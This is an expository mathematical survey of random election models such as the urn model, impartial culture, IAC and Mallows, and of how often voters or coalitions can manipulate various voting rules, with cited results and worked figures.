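Notation varies between papers. Walsh, in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010), uses *a* for the number of extra votes, as here. Szufa and colleagues use α for the normalised parameter, which is *b* here. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) uses α for the number of extra copies, with α = 1 for IAC and α = 10 for a more correlated model called URN.

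The two meanings of α = 10 give very different elections. With five candidates, ten extra copies give the second voter a 1 in 13 chance of copying the first. A normalised parameter of 10 means 1,200 extra copies and a 10 in 11 chance.

Even when the meaning is clear, a fixed number of copies is a poor choice for comparing elections with different numbers of candidates. In *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, Brandt, Geist and Strobel returned exactly ten copies in elections with two to ten candidates. The second voter copies the first 83% of the time with two candidates, but only about three times in a million with ten. If a paradox becomes more common as candidates are added, the cause could be the extra candidates, the loss of correlation between votes, or both.

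Software can mix the conventions too. pref_voting's documentation, *Generate Profiles*, defines α as the normalised parameter, with a value of 1/m! for IAC. But it then describes the preset "URN-0.3" as the urn with α = 0.3 · m!, which makes sense only if α is a number of copies. Under the documentation's definition, the second voter would copy the first 97% of the time with five candidates, compared with 23% for b = 0.3. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper follows is to check its value for IAC, which is 1 if the parameter counts copies and 1/m! if it is normalised.

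### The shares of each ranking in a large electorate

As more voters draw, the proportions in the urn approach a limit, which differs from one election to the next. Early draws can shift the proportions a lot, but a few more balls barely affect an urn that already holds thousands. As Pritchard and Wilson explain in *Multi-District Preference Modelling*, if the urn gains one ball per draw, the limiting shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution for sets of shares that add up to one. Its parameters are the numbers of balls of each colour at the start.

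To apply this to an urn that gains *a* balls, we only need to change the units. Drawing depends on proportions, so starting with one ball per ranking and adding *a* is equivalent to starting with 1/a of a ball and adding one. Each of the m! parameters is therefore 1/a, and the density of a set of shares p_r is proportional to

∏ᵣ p_r^(1/a − 1).

The parameters add up to m!/a, which is 1/b.

With *a* = 1, the exponent is zero and all sets of shares have the same density, which is IAC for a very large electorate. With *a* > 1, the exponent is negative and the density is highest where some rankings have almost no voters. With *a* < 1, which the sampling algorithm allows, the density peaks where all rankings have equal shares. As *a* approaches zero, this peak narrows and the model approaches impartial culture.

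In the simplest case, there are two candidates, x and y, and so only two rankings. With a = 1, the share of voters who prefer x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so it falls between 45% and 55% in only about one large election in ten. Under impartial culture with 10,000 voters, the share is practically certain to fall in that range. With a = 5, one of the candidates gets more than 95% of the votes in about 58% of large elections.

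Pritchard and Wilson add that once the limiting shares are known, the votes are independent draws from them. An urn election is therefore equivalent to choosing a culture at random from the Dirichlet distribution and then letting every voter draw from it independently. For three candidates and a million voters, this is also a faster way to sample, because a program can draw six shares once and then generate the count for each ranking, instead of deciding a million times whether to copy an earlier vote.

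The two steps also explain why large urn elections behave so differently from impartial culture. The urn's underlying shares almost always favour some candidate, and the actual vote shares tend to get closer to them as the electorate grows. Margins therefore usually grow in proportion to n, rather than √n as under impartial culture.

Cycles have a different origin too. Lackner and Lackner quote a formula of Gehrlein's for the chance that a Condorcet winner exists under IAC with three candidates and an odd number of voters:

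15(n + 3)² / [16(n + 2)(n + 4)].

For n = 3 this is 27/28, which matches the 1/28 chance of a cycle in the earlier table. For large n it approaches 15/16, so 6.25% of elections have a cycle, compared with 8.77% under impartial culture. Cycles under impartial culture arise by chance when voters are sampled, whereas those under IAC occur because one in sixteen of the randomly chosen cultures already has a majority cycle, which drawing more voters would not remove.

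### The k-urn is a different model

Some researchers use the urn's name for a different construction. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, simulated strategic voting with what they call 2-urn and 3-urn models, citing Berg for them. In their k-urn, k rankings each make up 1/(k + 1) of the urn, and all the other rankings together make up the remaining 1/(k + 1). Voters then draw from this urn, whose contents stay fixed.

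A 2-urn election with 10,000 voters therefore always has two main groups of 3,333 voters each, give or take about 47. In a Pólya–Eggenberger urn, the sizes of the groups vary widely from one election to the next. Raising *b* also makes two voters more likely to agree, while raising *k* makes them less likely to agree because it divides the electorate into more groups. Results for a "3-urn" therefore cannot be read as results for a = 3 or b = 3.

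## How similar voters are at each setting of the urn

An election is hard to picture from a value such as b = 0.05. The chance that two voters agree, the number of different rankings cast, and the size of the largest bloc of identical voters give a clearer picture, and we can calculate all three from the contents of the urn.

After the first voter has drawn, the urn holds m! + a balls, and 1 + a of them carry that voter's ranking. The second voter therefore agrees with the first with probability

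(1 + a)/(m! + a) = b/(1 + b) + [1/(1 + b)] · (1/m!).

Here b/(1 + b) is the chance that the second voter copies the first, and the rest of the formula is the chance of a fresh draw that matches. The formula holds for any two voters because their order makes no difference.

With b = 0.05, two voters agree 20.6% of the time when there are three candidates and 5.6% of the time when there are five. Copying accounts for 4.8 percentage points in both cases. The probability of copying, b/(1 + b), is therefore comparable across different numbers of candidates, but the agreement rate is not.

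### A hundred voters

A voter who follows i others makes a fresh draw with probability 1/(1 + ib), so the expected number of fresh draws among n voters is the sum of these probabilities for i from 0 to n − 1. At b = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. It is about 5.4 for 128 voters, and doubling the electorate adds only 0.7. At b = 0.05, 128 voters make about 40 fresh draws.

Two fresh draws can produce the same ranking, so the number of distinct rankings may be smaller. A particular ranking is missing from the election with probability

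∏ (m! − 1 + ia)/(m! + ia), for i from 0 to n − 1,

and the expected number of distinct rankings is m! times one minus this product. With five candidates and 100 voters, it is 68 under impartial culture, 31 at b = 0.05 and 5.1 at b = 1.

An election is unanimous if every voter after the first matches the ballots already cast. The probability of this is the product of (1 + ia)/(m! + ia) for i from 1 to n − 1. When b = 1 and there are many candidates, each factor is close to i/(i + 1), so the product is close to 1/n, the lower bound given earlier. With only three candidates, chance matches raise the probability for 100 voters from 1% to 2.3%.

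| Three candidates, 100 voters | b = 0 (IC) | b = 0.05 | b = 1/6 (IAC) | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two voters agree | 16.7% | 20.6% | 28.6% | 58.3% |
| Expected fresh draws | 100 | 36 | 18 | 5.2 |
| Expected distinct rankings | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Chance of unanimity | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3% |
| Variance of a candidate's score, relative to IC | 1 | 5.7 | 15.1 | 50.5 |
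| Chance that over half the voters share one ranking (very large electorate) | 0 | 0.4% | 19% | 82% |

At b = 0.05, an election is much like one under impartial culture by most of these measures. All six rankings nearly always appear, and two voters agree only slightly more often. But the variance of a candidate's score is almost six times as large.

### Why weak copying has a large effect on scores

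Suppose that the points each voter gives to some candidate have variance σ². With probability b/(1 + b), the second voter copies the first and gives the candidate exactly the same points. Otherwise, the second voter's points are independent of the first's. The correlation between their points is therefore b/(1 + b), and the same is true for any other two voters. Adding the variances of n voters and the covariances of their n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the variance of the candidate's total score:

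nσ² · [1 + (n − 1) · b/(1 + b)].

A correlation of 0.048 between two voters is small, but its effect on the variance of a candidate's score adds up over the 9,900 ordered pairs among 100 voters. In the earlier example with Borda's rule and three candidates, copying raises the standard deviation of a candidate's score from 8.2 points to 20 at b = 0.05, 32 under IAC and 58 at b = 1, while the average stays at 100. The gap between two candidates' scores is also a sum over voters, so its variance grows by the same factor as that of a single score.

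The effect also increases with the size of the electorate. With 10,000 voters and b = 0.05, the variance is 477 times its value under impartial culture. As n grows, the standard deviation of the average score per voter levels off at the value that (1 + b)/b independent voters would produce. This number of voters is 21 at b = 0.05, 7 under IAC with three candidates, and 2 at b = 1.

This equivalence holds for the variance of scores but not for elections in general. McCabe-Dansted and Slinko varied both b and the number of voters, from 5 to 85, and mapped how the similarities between voting rules changed. The points on their map formed a grid, with b changing the results mainly in one direction and the number of voters mainly in the other. If more copying were equivalent to fewer voters, the points would have fallen along a line.

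### How large the largest bloc is

With many candidates, two fresh draws almost never give the same ranking, so each fresh draw starts a new bloc. Probability theorists call this way of forming groups the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter one at a time and either join an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or start a new one. In the one-parameter version, a customer who finds i people seated starts a new table with probability θ/(i + θ). This equals the urn's probability of a fresh draw, 1/(1 + ib), if θ = 1/b.

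At b = 1, we can find the chance of a majority bloc by counting permutations, using a seating rule described in *Limit theorems for random permutations induced by Chinese restaurant processes* (2024). When i people are seated at round tables, the next customer either sits directly to the left of one of them or starts a new table, and these i + 1 options are equally likely. After n customers, all n! seating plans are equally likely. Each plan corresponds to one permutation of the customers, in which everyone maps to the neighbour on their left and every table is a cycle.

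If k is more than n/2, then n!/k of the n! permutations contain a cycle of length k, so a random permutation has one with probability 1/k. No permutation can have two cycles that long, so these probabilities add. The chance that one bloc contains more than half of 100 voters is therefore 1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/100, or 68.8%. As the electorate grows, the sum approaches ln 2, or 69.3%. This agrees with a theorem in *A View From The Bridge Spanning Combinatorics and Probability* (2021), which gives the limiting distribution of the longest cycle in terms of the Dickman function. The function's value at 2 is 1 − ln 2, the limiting probability that no cycle covers more than half the permutation.

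For other values of b, we can use a density from *Poisson–Dirichlet Limit Theorems in Combinatorial Applications via Multi-Intensities* (2014). When the largest bloc's share x is above one half, the density reduces to

(1/b)(1 − x)^(1/b − 1) / x.

Integrating from one half to one gives the probability that a single bloc contains more than half the voters. This is ln 2, or about 69%, at b = 1, 39% at b = 0.5 and about two in a million at b = 0.05. These figures assume many candidates. With three candidates, separate fresh draws often give the same ranking, so their blocs merge and the probability at b = 1 rises to the 82% shown in the table.

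The size of a typical voter's own bloc is easier to find. Berestycki (2009), in *Recent Progress in Coalescent Theory*, points out that the expected share of the electorate in a given voter's bloc equals the expected sum of the squared bloc shares. Both equal the chance that two voters belong to the same bloc, which is b/(1 + b) when there are many candidates. At b = 1, a voter's bloc therefore contains about half the electorate on average, but with n voters its size is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n.

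### Two elections with the same blocs

None of these quantities depends on which rankings the blocs hold. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank abc. The quantities are the same whether the other 40 hold the opposite ranking, cba, or rank acb and differ from the majority only on the order of b and c.

| | 60 abc, 40 cba | 60 abc, 40 acb |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two voters agree | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Plurality scores (a, b, c) | 60, 0, 40 | 100, 0, 0 |
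| Borda scores | 120, 100, 80 | 200, 60, 40 |
| Antiplurality scores | 60, 100, 40 | 100, 60, 40 |

When the blocs are opposed, plurality and Borda elect a, but antiplurality elects b, who is nobody's first choice. All three rules elect a by a wide margin when the blocs are nearly identical.

Kendall's coefficient of concordance measures how far the candidates' average positions on the ballots differ. It is 0 when all the averages are equal and 1 when every voter has the same ranking. The coefficient is 0.04 for the opposed election and 0.76 for the other.

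Bloc sizes do not determine whether there is a Condorcet winner either. Groups of 40, 35 and 25 voters produce a majority cycle if they rank abc, bca and cab respectively, but if they rank abc, acb and bac, a beats both rivals. In 1987, Gehrlein compared 21 measures of homogeneity by how closely they were related to the existence of a Condorcet winner. Measures based only on the proportions of voters with each ranking had no strong general relationship to it. Measures that also used the content of the rankings did much better, and Kendall's coefficient did best.

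The number of distinct rankings is a particularly weak measure of how similar voters are. Hashemi and Endriss, in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, generated a million impartial-culture elections with 50 voters and five candidates, and this number took only 22 different values. They also counted the pairs of candidates that each pair of voters ordered differently, and the sum of these counts took 660 different values. They then sampled elections from students' rankings of university courses. Of the four measures they plotted, the number of distinct rankings was worst at separating these elections from the impartial-culture ones.

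In the urn model, one bloc's ranking is unrelated to another's. With ten candidates, two blocs disagree on an average of 22.5 of the 45 pairs of candidates. Extreme cases such as fully opposed blocs are therefore very rare, so a researcher who wants to study polarised electorates has to build them another way. Szufa and colleagues, for example, add a reference point to their map, an artificial "antagonism" election in which half the voters hold one ranking and the rest hold its reverse.

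### Similar voters without identical ballots

Voters can also resemble each other without forming blocs. In the Mallows model, each voter independently draws a ranking, and rankings closer to a central ranking are more likely. A ranking's distance from the central ranking is the number of pairs of candidates that the two order differently, and its probability is proportional to φ^distance, where φ is between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 this is impartial culture, and as φ approaches 0 voters converge on the central ranking.

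In a Mallows model with three candidates, φ = 0.5 and central ranking abc, a voter's ranking is abc with probability 38%, bac or acb with 19% each, bca or cab with 9.5% each, and cba with 4.8%. Two voters have the same ranking 23.8% of the time, as in an urn with b = 0.094. However, about two thirds of a large Mallows electorate prefer a to b in every election with this centre, while in the urn the size and direction of the majority vary from one election to the next.

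The contrast is sharper with ten candidates. At φ = 0.5, each voter has at least a two-thirds chance of ordering any two candidates as the central ranking does. But only about one pair of voters in 7,000 has identical ballots, so the electorate looks almost as varied as under impartial culture by the measures in the first table.

Voters can also be similar in having single-peaked preferences, the pattern described earlier in which each voter likes candidates less and less in each direction from their favourite on a shared line, or axis. If the axis is a, b, c, voters can rank abc, bac, bca or cba, but nobody can put b last. Two voters can therefore hold opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, and still agree on how the candidates are arranged.

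For m candidates, 2^(m − 1) rankings are single-peaked on a given axis, which is 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings when there are ten candidates. In a model by Walsh, these 512 rankings are equally likely, so two voters have the same ranking with a probability of only 1 in 512, but there is always a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd.

The urn does not order candidates along an axis, but it sometimes produces single-peaked elections because few distinct rankings appear. With three candidates, an election is single-peaked if at least one candidate is never ranked last. For ten voters, Lackner and Lackner give a probability of 5% under impartial culture, and their formula for IAC gives 27%. Applying the same condition at b = 1 gives 78%. With 100 voters, the probability under IAC falls to 0.5%.

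### When voting rules choose the same winner

If most voters want the same candidate, most voting rules should elect that candidate. McCabe-Dansted and Slinko's experiment with 26 rules largely confirms this. They measured, among other things, Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. With 85 voters and five candidates, plurality's efficiency rose from 59% at b = 0 to 82% at b = 0.2 and 95% at b = 1. Even a dictatorship of the first voter improved, from 24% to 71%, because many other voters had copied that voter's ballot.

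The efficiency of Borda's rule hardly changed: it was 85% at b = 0, 84% at b = 0.2 and 87% at b = 1. Antiplurality's efficiency fell from 53% at b = 0 to 35% at b = 0.4, then recovered only to 45% at b = 1. McCabe-Dansted and Slinko could not explain why neither efficiency rises or falls steadily with b, but they do explain why antiplurality remains so different from other rules. Under antiplurality, a large bloc of voters with the same ranking gives a point to every candidate except its last choice. The bloc's favourite therefore gets no advantage over its second choice, and the remaining voters decide between them.

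More copying can also make two rules disagree more often. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so it can differ from Borda's rule only when a Condorcet winner exists and Borda's rule doesn't elect that candidate. With 25 voters and five candidates, a Condorcet winner existed in 76% of elections at b = 0, and Borda's rule missed it in 14% of those. The two rules therefore disagreed in about 11% of all elections, as McCabe-Dansted and Slinko observed. At b = 0.5, a Condorcet winner existed in 91% of elections and Borda's rule missed it in about the same share of those as before, so disagreement rose to 14%. Disagreement fell to 9% at b = 2, where Borda's rule missed fewer Condorcet winners.

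Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski, in *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions*, study the same question for very large electorates. With three candidates and b < 2/3, they find that all scoring rules elect the same winner at least half the time, and that plurality and Borda agree at least three quarters of the time. With four candidates and b < 1/6, these bounds are one quarter and three fifths. They estimate the probabilities by random sampling from the urn's limiting distribution. The results do not cover b = 1.

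These bounds do not show that copying makes all scoring rules agree more often. Under impartial culture, they all agree in 53.5% of large three-candidate elections, which is already above the urn's lower bound of one half. Antiplurality is again the reason agreement can stay so low. Suppose 95% of a large urn electorate ranks abc. Plurality and Borda elect a, but under antiplurality a and b each get a point from all of these voters, so the other 5% decide between them. Since the urn model is symmetric across the possible rankings of those remaining voters, a and b each win half the time, and all scoring rules agree in only about half of such elections. As the urn parameter b rises, a typical pair of rules can therefore agree more often while agreement among the whole family barely improves.

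Voting rules agree much more when voters share a central ranking. Mousseau and colleagues show that under the Mallows model with φ < 1, all scoring rules and all rules that respect Condorcet winners almost surely elect the central ranking's top candidate in a large electorate. Under Walsh's single-peaked model with an odd number of candidates, plurality, Borda and many other scoring rules almost surely elect the candidate in the middle of the axis. They also prove that under the urn model with fewer than four extra copies per draw, any two different scoring rules have a positive chance of disagreeing, however many people vote.

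The similarity of voters can affect how often voting rules agree, even within a single model. Hashemi and Endriss grouped their impartial-culture elections by the total disagreement between voters. As that total rose, Plurality agreed less often with Borda and Copeland, and Condorcet cycles became more common. An experiment that compares voting rules at a single value of b can therefore find small differences between them just because its voters are alike.

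## How often a single voter can manipulate

One ballot can change the winner only when the election is within about one vote of a different result. In a three-candidate plurality election where tied candidates share the win, if a leads b by one vote and c is third, a voter who ranks the candidates cba can vote for b to create a tie between a and b, which this voter prefers to a win for a. If a and b are already tied, the same switch makes b the only winner. If a leads by two votes, one switch is not enough, and voters who rank b first cannot do better than voting for b. The Nitzan–Kelly index for plurality is therefore roughly the chance that the top two totals are equal or one vote apart.

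### Why the index falls as 1/√n or 1/n

Under impartial culture with three candidates and n voters, the difference between the plurality totals of candidates a and b has variance 2n/3. For large n, this difference takes each of the values −1, 0 and +1 with probability about 1/√(2π · 2n/3), or 0.489/√n. There are three pairs of candidates, and the third candidate is behind a tied or nearly tied pair about half the time. The index is therefore about 3 × 3 × ½ × 0.489/√n = 2.20/√n, which is 2.2% for 10,000 voters.

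Under IAC, the totals spread over a range of order n. Each candidate comes first in two of the six rankings, so in a large electorate the first-place shares x, y and z have density 120xyz. Integrating this density along the line where x = y and z is smaller gives a probability of 0.509/n for each of the three differences. Summing over the three differences and the three pairs of candidates gives an index of about 4.58/n, or 0.046% for 10,000 voters.

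The same reasoning applies to other scoring rules. Let s be the typical size of the margin, which is √n under impartial culture and n under the urn model. If the margin divided by s has a density with a finite, positive value h at zero, the chance that the margin is at most c votes is about hc/s. The rule affects h and c, and the random model determines how fast s grows with n.

With two candidates, no voter can gain by lying, but a single ballot can still decide the result. In *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016) give the probability of this as about 0.798/√n under impartial culture and exactly 1/n under IAC, where n is the number of voters. With 101 voters, the probabilities are about 8% and 1%.

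They also show that correlation alone does not produce the faster fall. Suppose the electorate consists of couples, with votes correlated as under IAC within each couple and independent between couples. The chance of a decisive vote then falls only to 0.691/√n, and the rate remains 1/√n for larger groups as long as their size has a fixed limit. If the number of groups is fixed instead, and the groups grow with the electorate, the rate becomes 1/n. Copying in the urn has the stronger effect because it correlates every pair of voters.

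With many candidates, the 1/n rate under IAC may appear only in very large electorates. With three candidates, copying doubles the variance of a candidate's score once there are about eight voters. Doubling it takes about 122 voters with five candidates and 3.6 million with ten. A simulation of ten-candidate elections under IAC with a few thousand voters will therefore show the 1/√n rate.

### From the heuristic to a proof

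The density argument is not a proof, because a smooth curve on the scale of √n or n does not determine the probability of one particular whole number. Manipulation also requires a voter with the right ranking. Under rules that eliminate candidates, the result can depend on a near-tie in an early round. The density may also be infinite at zero, as happens under antiplurality with strong copying.

In *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, Slinko proves an upper bound for IAC that avoids these difficulties. Suppose k voters change their ballots under a scoring rule with whole-number weights, the largest being w. Each score moves by at most kw, so the winner can change only if two scores were within 2kw of each other. This leaves 4kw + 1 possible differences between any two scores. Each difference gives a linear equation in the numbers of voters who hold each ranking, and Slinko shows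 that the fraction of voting situations satisfying any one such equation is at most a constant over n. The chance that some k voters can change the winner is therefore at most a constant times k/n. The result covers all scoring rules and rules that eliminate candidates by their scores, including Hare's and Nanson's.

The bound is very loose. For three-candidate plurality and one voter, the constants in the proof give more than 5,000/n, while the actual rate is 4.58/n. Slinko also cites exact limits for single-voter manipulation with three candidates, 25/(12n) for Borda and 5/(4n) for Copeland. Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* proves a bound under impartial culture of a constant times k/√n for scoring rules that give every place a different weight.

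How ties are broken changes the constants even in very large electorates. If plurality breaks ties alphabetically, a switch that just produces a tie helps the voter only if the candidate who gained the vote wins the tie-break. Two of the three differences then allow manipulation, and the rate under IAC drops from 4.58/n to 3.06/n.

### Measurements under impartial culture

Ivanov measured the index for nine rules with three candidates and 3 to 10,000 voters. The results for Hare's procedure follow the 1/√n prediction closely.

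| Hare's procedure, impartial culture | n = 90 | n = 990 | n = 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, risk-loving voters | 0.0788 | 0.0253 | 0.00804 |
| Index × √n | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Index, risk-averse voters | 0.0954 | 0.0265 | 0.00814 |
| Index × √n | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

If every index is a constant divided by √n, the ratio between two rules' indices should stabilize as the electorate grows, and Ivanov finds that it does. Nanson's rule was the least manipulable in every electorate above a certain size, which was between 20 and 74 voters depending on how voters compare tied sets of winners. In smaller electorates, Hare's procedure was sometimes less manipulable.

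Under one of these methods of comparison, the inverse Borda rule, which drops the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round, had an average index 1.09 times Nanson's. The ratio was 1.39 for Hare, 1.45 for Black, 2.22 for Borda, 3.70 for antiplurality and 3.81 for plurality. Combined with the Hare figures, these ratios imply an index of about 0.022 for plurality with 9,990 voters, which agrees with 2.20/√n.

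The index falls unevenly as the number of voters grows. Ivanov finds a pattern that repeats every two voters for Nanson, every three for plurality and probably every six for Hare, but no visible cycle for Borda. The result of comparing rules at a single small electorate size can therefore depend on whether that size is, for example, even or divisible by three.

### Measurements under IAC

In 2015, Aleskerov, Karabekyan and two co-authors ran the same kind of experiment under IAC. For each setting, they generated one million elections with three candidates. They tested plurality, 2-approval, Borda, Black, Hare, Nanson and the threshold rule in electorates of up to 10,000 voters. Under 2-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top two candidates, so with three candidates it is the same as antiplurality, and the candidate with the fewest last places wins. The threshold rule also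 elects the candidate with the fewest last places, but breaks ties by counting second-to-last places, and so on.

Tied candidates shared the win, so voters had to compare sets of winners. The study modeled risk-averse voters with Leximin, which compares the worst candidate in each set first, and risk-loving voters with Leximax, which compares the best first.

All the indices fell as the electorate grew. Under Leximin, Nanson's rule had the lowest index, which never rose above 0.15 and was 0.012 at 100 voters. Under Leximax, Hare's procedure had the lowest index in small electorates and Nanson's rule had the lowest in larger ones. Between 1,000 and 10,000 voters, Nanson's Leximin curve was close to 1/n, which the study suggests as a possible approximation. At 10,000 voters, a rate of 1/n means only about 100 manipulable elections in a sample of one million, with a sampling error of about 10%.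 The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the index falls in proportion to 1/n than it does for the exact constant of proportionality.

The study compared plurality, Hare and Nanson under the two random models, using Leximin. Above about 30 voters, all three rules had a lower index under IAC than under impartial culture. Plurality under IAC was even less manipulable than Nanson's rule under impartial culture. With 100 voters, an exact count of voting situations gives 4.2% for plurality under IAC, while the value for Nanson's rule under impartial culture, inferred from Ivanov's figures, is roughly 6%. The random model therefore affected the index more than the choice among these three rules.

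The two models' results were closer on which rule was least manipulable. In electorates of up to 20 voters, that rule differed between the models in about 20% of cases.

They agree less well on which rule is most manipulable. The study's abstract names plurality as the worst under IAC, but its charts show 2-approval as the worst under both Leximin and Leximax. The only exceptions under Leximin were electorates of three and six voters. The index for 2-approval reached about 0.45 under Leximin and 0.64 under Leximax.

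Exact counts agree with the charts. With 100 voters, the index under IAC is 6.3% for 2-approval and 4.2% for plurality, and for a large number of voters n, the rates are 6.67/n and 4.58/n. A close result under 2-approval requires two candidates with nearly equal numbers of last places and a third with more, while a close result under plurality requires two with nearly equal numbers of first places and a third with fewer. Under impartial culture, the third total is equally likely to be above or below the other two, so both rules have the rate 2.20/√n. Under IAC, it is above them 16 times out of 27, so the rate is higher for 2-approval.

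This correction also weakens the comparison between the models. The study used plurality as its example of the worst rule, but 2-approval under IAC, at 6.3%, is about level with Nanson's rule under impartial culture at 100 voters. The worst rule under IAC is clearly less manipulable than the best rule under impartial culture only in larger electorates.

### Could a better rule make manipulation negligible?

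These measurements cover only familiar rules, and an unfamiliar one might be manipulable much less often. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, prove a limit on how much less often under impartial culture. Let ε be the smallest share of profiles whose winner must change to turn the rule into a dictatorship, or into a rule under which only two of the three candidates can ever win. Pick a profile of n voters, one of those voters and a replacement ballot at random. The replacement gives the voter a better result with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a tiny constant. If the rule treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n, where C′ is a more reasonable constant.

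Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike. The share of manipulable profiles is then at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰), where ε is the distance from dictatorship. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition of equal treatment. If a rule differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a share ε of profiles, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

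ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

For three candidates and 100 voters, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound is less than 10⁻²⁵⁰, whereas the actual index for plurality is about 20%. They state that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. The theorem rules out an exponential fall in manipulability for any rule that stays a fixed distance from the non-manipulable ones. It does not give the index of any particular rule or show which of two rules is safer.

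These theorems also do not show how many voters have an opportunity to manipulate. Friedgut and colleagues point out that successful manipulations might be concentrated among a few voters while most have none. Under plurality with impartial culture, however, no voter can manipulate in most large elections, but when manipulation is possible, between about a sixth and a third of the voters have a ranking that lets them do it.

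All three theorems assume that every profile is equally likely. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026), a paper on measuring manipulability, criticizes studies in this field for often assuming distributions that are far from realistic, such as impartial culture and its variants.

 

No such theorem can hold for every distribution. Friedgut and colleagues note that for any rule, one could choose a distribution that produces only profiles where nobody can manipulate. Mossel and Rácz, in *Election Manipulation*, list extending the result to other distributions as an open problem.

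Comparing the two models gives a weaker bound for IAC with three candidates. In a large electorate, no voting situation has a probability above about 2.2/n^2.5 under impartial culture, while each has a probability of about 120/n⁵ under IAC. Moving from impartial culture to IAC therefore divides the probability of any set of voting situations by at most about n^2.5/55. Both models also make all profiles within a situation equally likely, so a polynomial lower bound under impartial culture remains polynomial under IAC. With m candidates, the factor grows as n^((m! − 1)/2), so the comparison is useless for ten candidates.

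### When one bloc decides the election

No one appears to have published measurements of the Nitzan–Kelly index at values of b above the one that gives IAC. *Эффективные вычислительные схемы расчета манипулируемости процедур агрегирования* (Ivanov, 2020) covers 27 rules, three to five candidates and up to 100 voters, but only under impartial culture and IAC. *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity* (Lepelley and Valognes, 2003) varies the similarity of voters but covers manipulation by coalitions. Walsh used b = 1 for STV but measured how often one voter can elect a randomly chosen candidate, whose election need not benefit that voter.

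For plurality and antiplurality, we can calculate the index from the urn's formula. With three candidates and b = 1, the probability that A, B and C voters rank a, b and c first is g(A)g(B)g(C), where g(0) = 1 and

g(k) = (1/3)(4/3)(7/3) ⋯ (k − 2/3) / k!.

The same formula gives the probabilities for last places. Adding up the close results in which a suitable voter exists gives the last column of this table.

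| Three candidates, tied candidates share the win | Impartial culture | IAC | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 100 voters | 20% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Antiplurality, 100 voters | 21% | 6.3% | 12% |
| Plurality, large n | 2.20/√n | 4.58/n | 1.40/n |
| Antiplurality, large n | 2.20/√n | 6.67/n | order of n^(−2/3) |

Under plurality at b = 1, one ranking usually has a majority, so its favourite wins easily and no single voter can change the result. The same holds for Hare's and Nanson's rules, which always elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

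Antiplurality is about twice as manipulable at b = 1 as under IAC. In 5.2% of elections with 100 voters, everyone ranks the same candidate last. If that candidate is c, then a and b tie with 100 points each, and any voter, even in a unanimous electorate, can elect their favourite alone by moving the other to last place. Breaking ties alphabetically lowers the index at b = 1 to about 8%, still about double the corresponding figure under IAC.

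The density argument also fails here. A large bloc often leaves two candidates with almost no last-place votes, so narrow antiplurality margins are unusually common. The density of the margin at zero is infinite once b reaches 2/3, and when b exceeds 2/3 the index falls more slowly than 1/n.

Strong copying can also reduce the chance of a decisive vote to below 1/n. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) presents Toby Ord's proof that, in a two-candidate election that is not a foregone conclusion, this chance cannot be much lower than 1/n. The proof assumes that the vote share's distribution has a single peak. A two-candidate urn with a > 1 violates this assumption because its vote shares cluster near 0 and 100%. With a = 5, the chance of a decisive vote is about 0.32/n.

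## How often a coalition can manipulate

As the earlier Borda example with 10,000 voters showed, a single voter can hardly ever change the result of a large impartial-culture election, but a coalition nearly always can. A coalition's chances depend on how far the runner-up trails the winner and on how many voters who prefer the runner-up to the winner could help it more by changing their ballots.

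### When some coalition almost always exists

Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush proved in 1996 that, under impartial culture, every scoring rule except antiplurality becomes manipulable by some coalition with probability approaching one. Pritchard and Slinko give a short proof in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*. Suppose a wins and b is second. In a large electorate, about n/m! voters hold each ranking that puts a last and b second to last. If these voters move b to the top and leave the other candidates in order, b gains a fixed number of points per voter and no other candidate gains any. Since a's lead is only of order √n, there are more than enough of these voters to make b win.

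The proof fails for antiplurality because second-to-last place earns a full point. Voters can help b only by ranking a last, which takes a point from a but gives one to the candidate they had ranked last. With three candidates, this works only if a's score falls to b's before c's rises to it, so b's score must be above the average of the three, as it is in half of large elections.

Hare's procedure is another exception. With three candidates under impartial culture, the probability that some coalition can manipulate it tends to a limit strictly between zero and one as the electorate grows. Simulations in Durand's *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) suggest that this is also true with more candidates. For most rules the limit is one, so in large electorates under impartial culture they differ in the size of the manipulating coalition rather than in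 the probability that one exists.

### The smallest coalition under impartial culture

Pritchard and Wilson reduce the search for the smallest coalition to a small linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. They scale the weights so that w₁ = 1 and wₘ = 0, and write the scores of the winner and runner-up as S_a and S_b.

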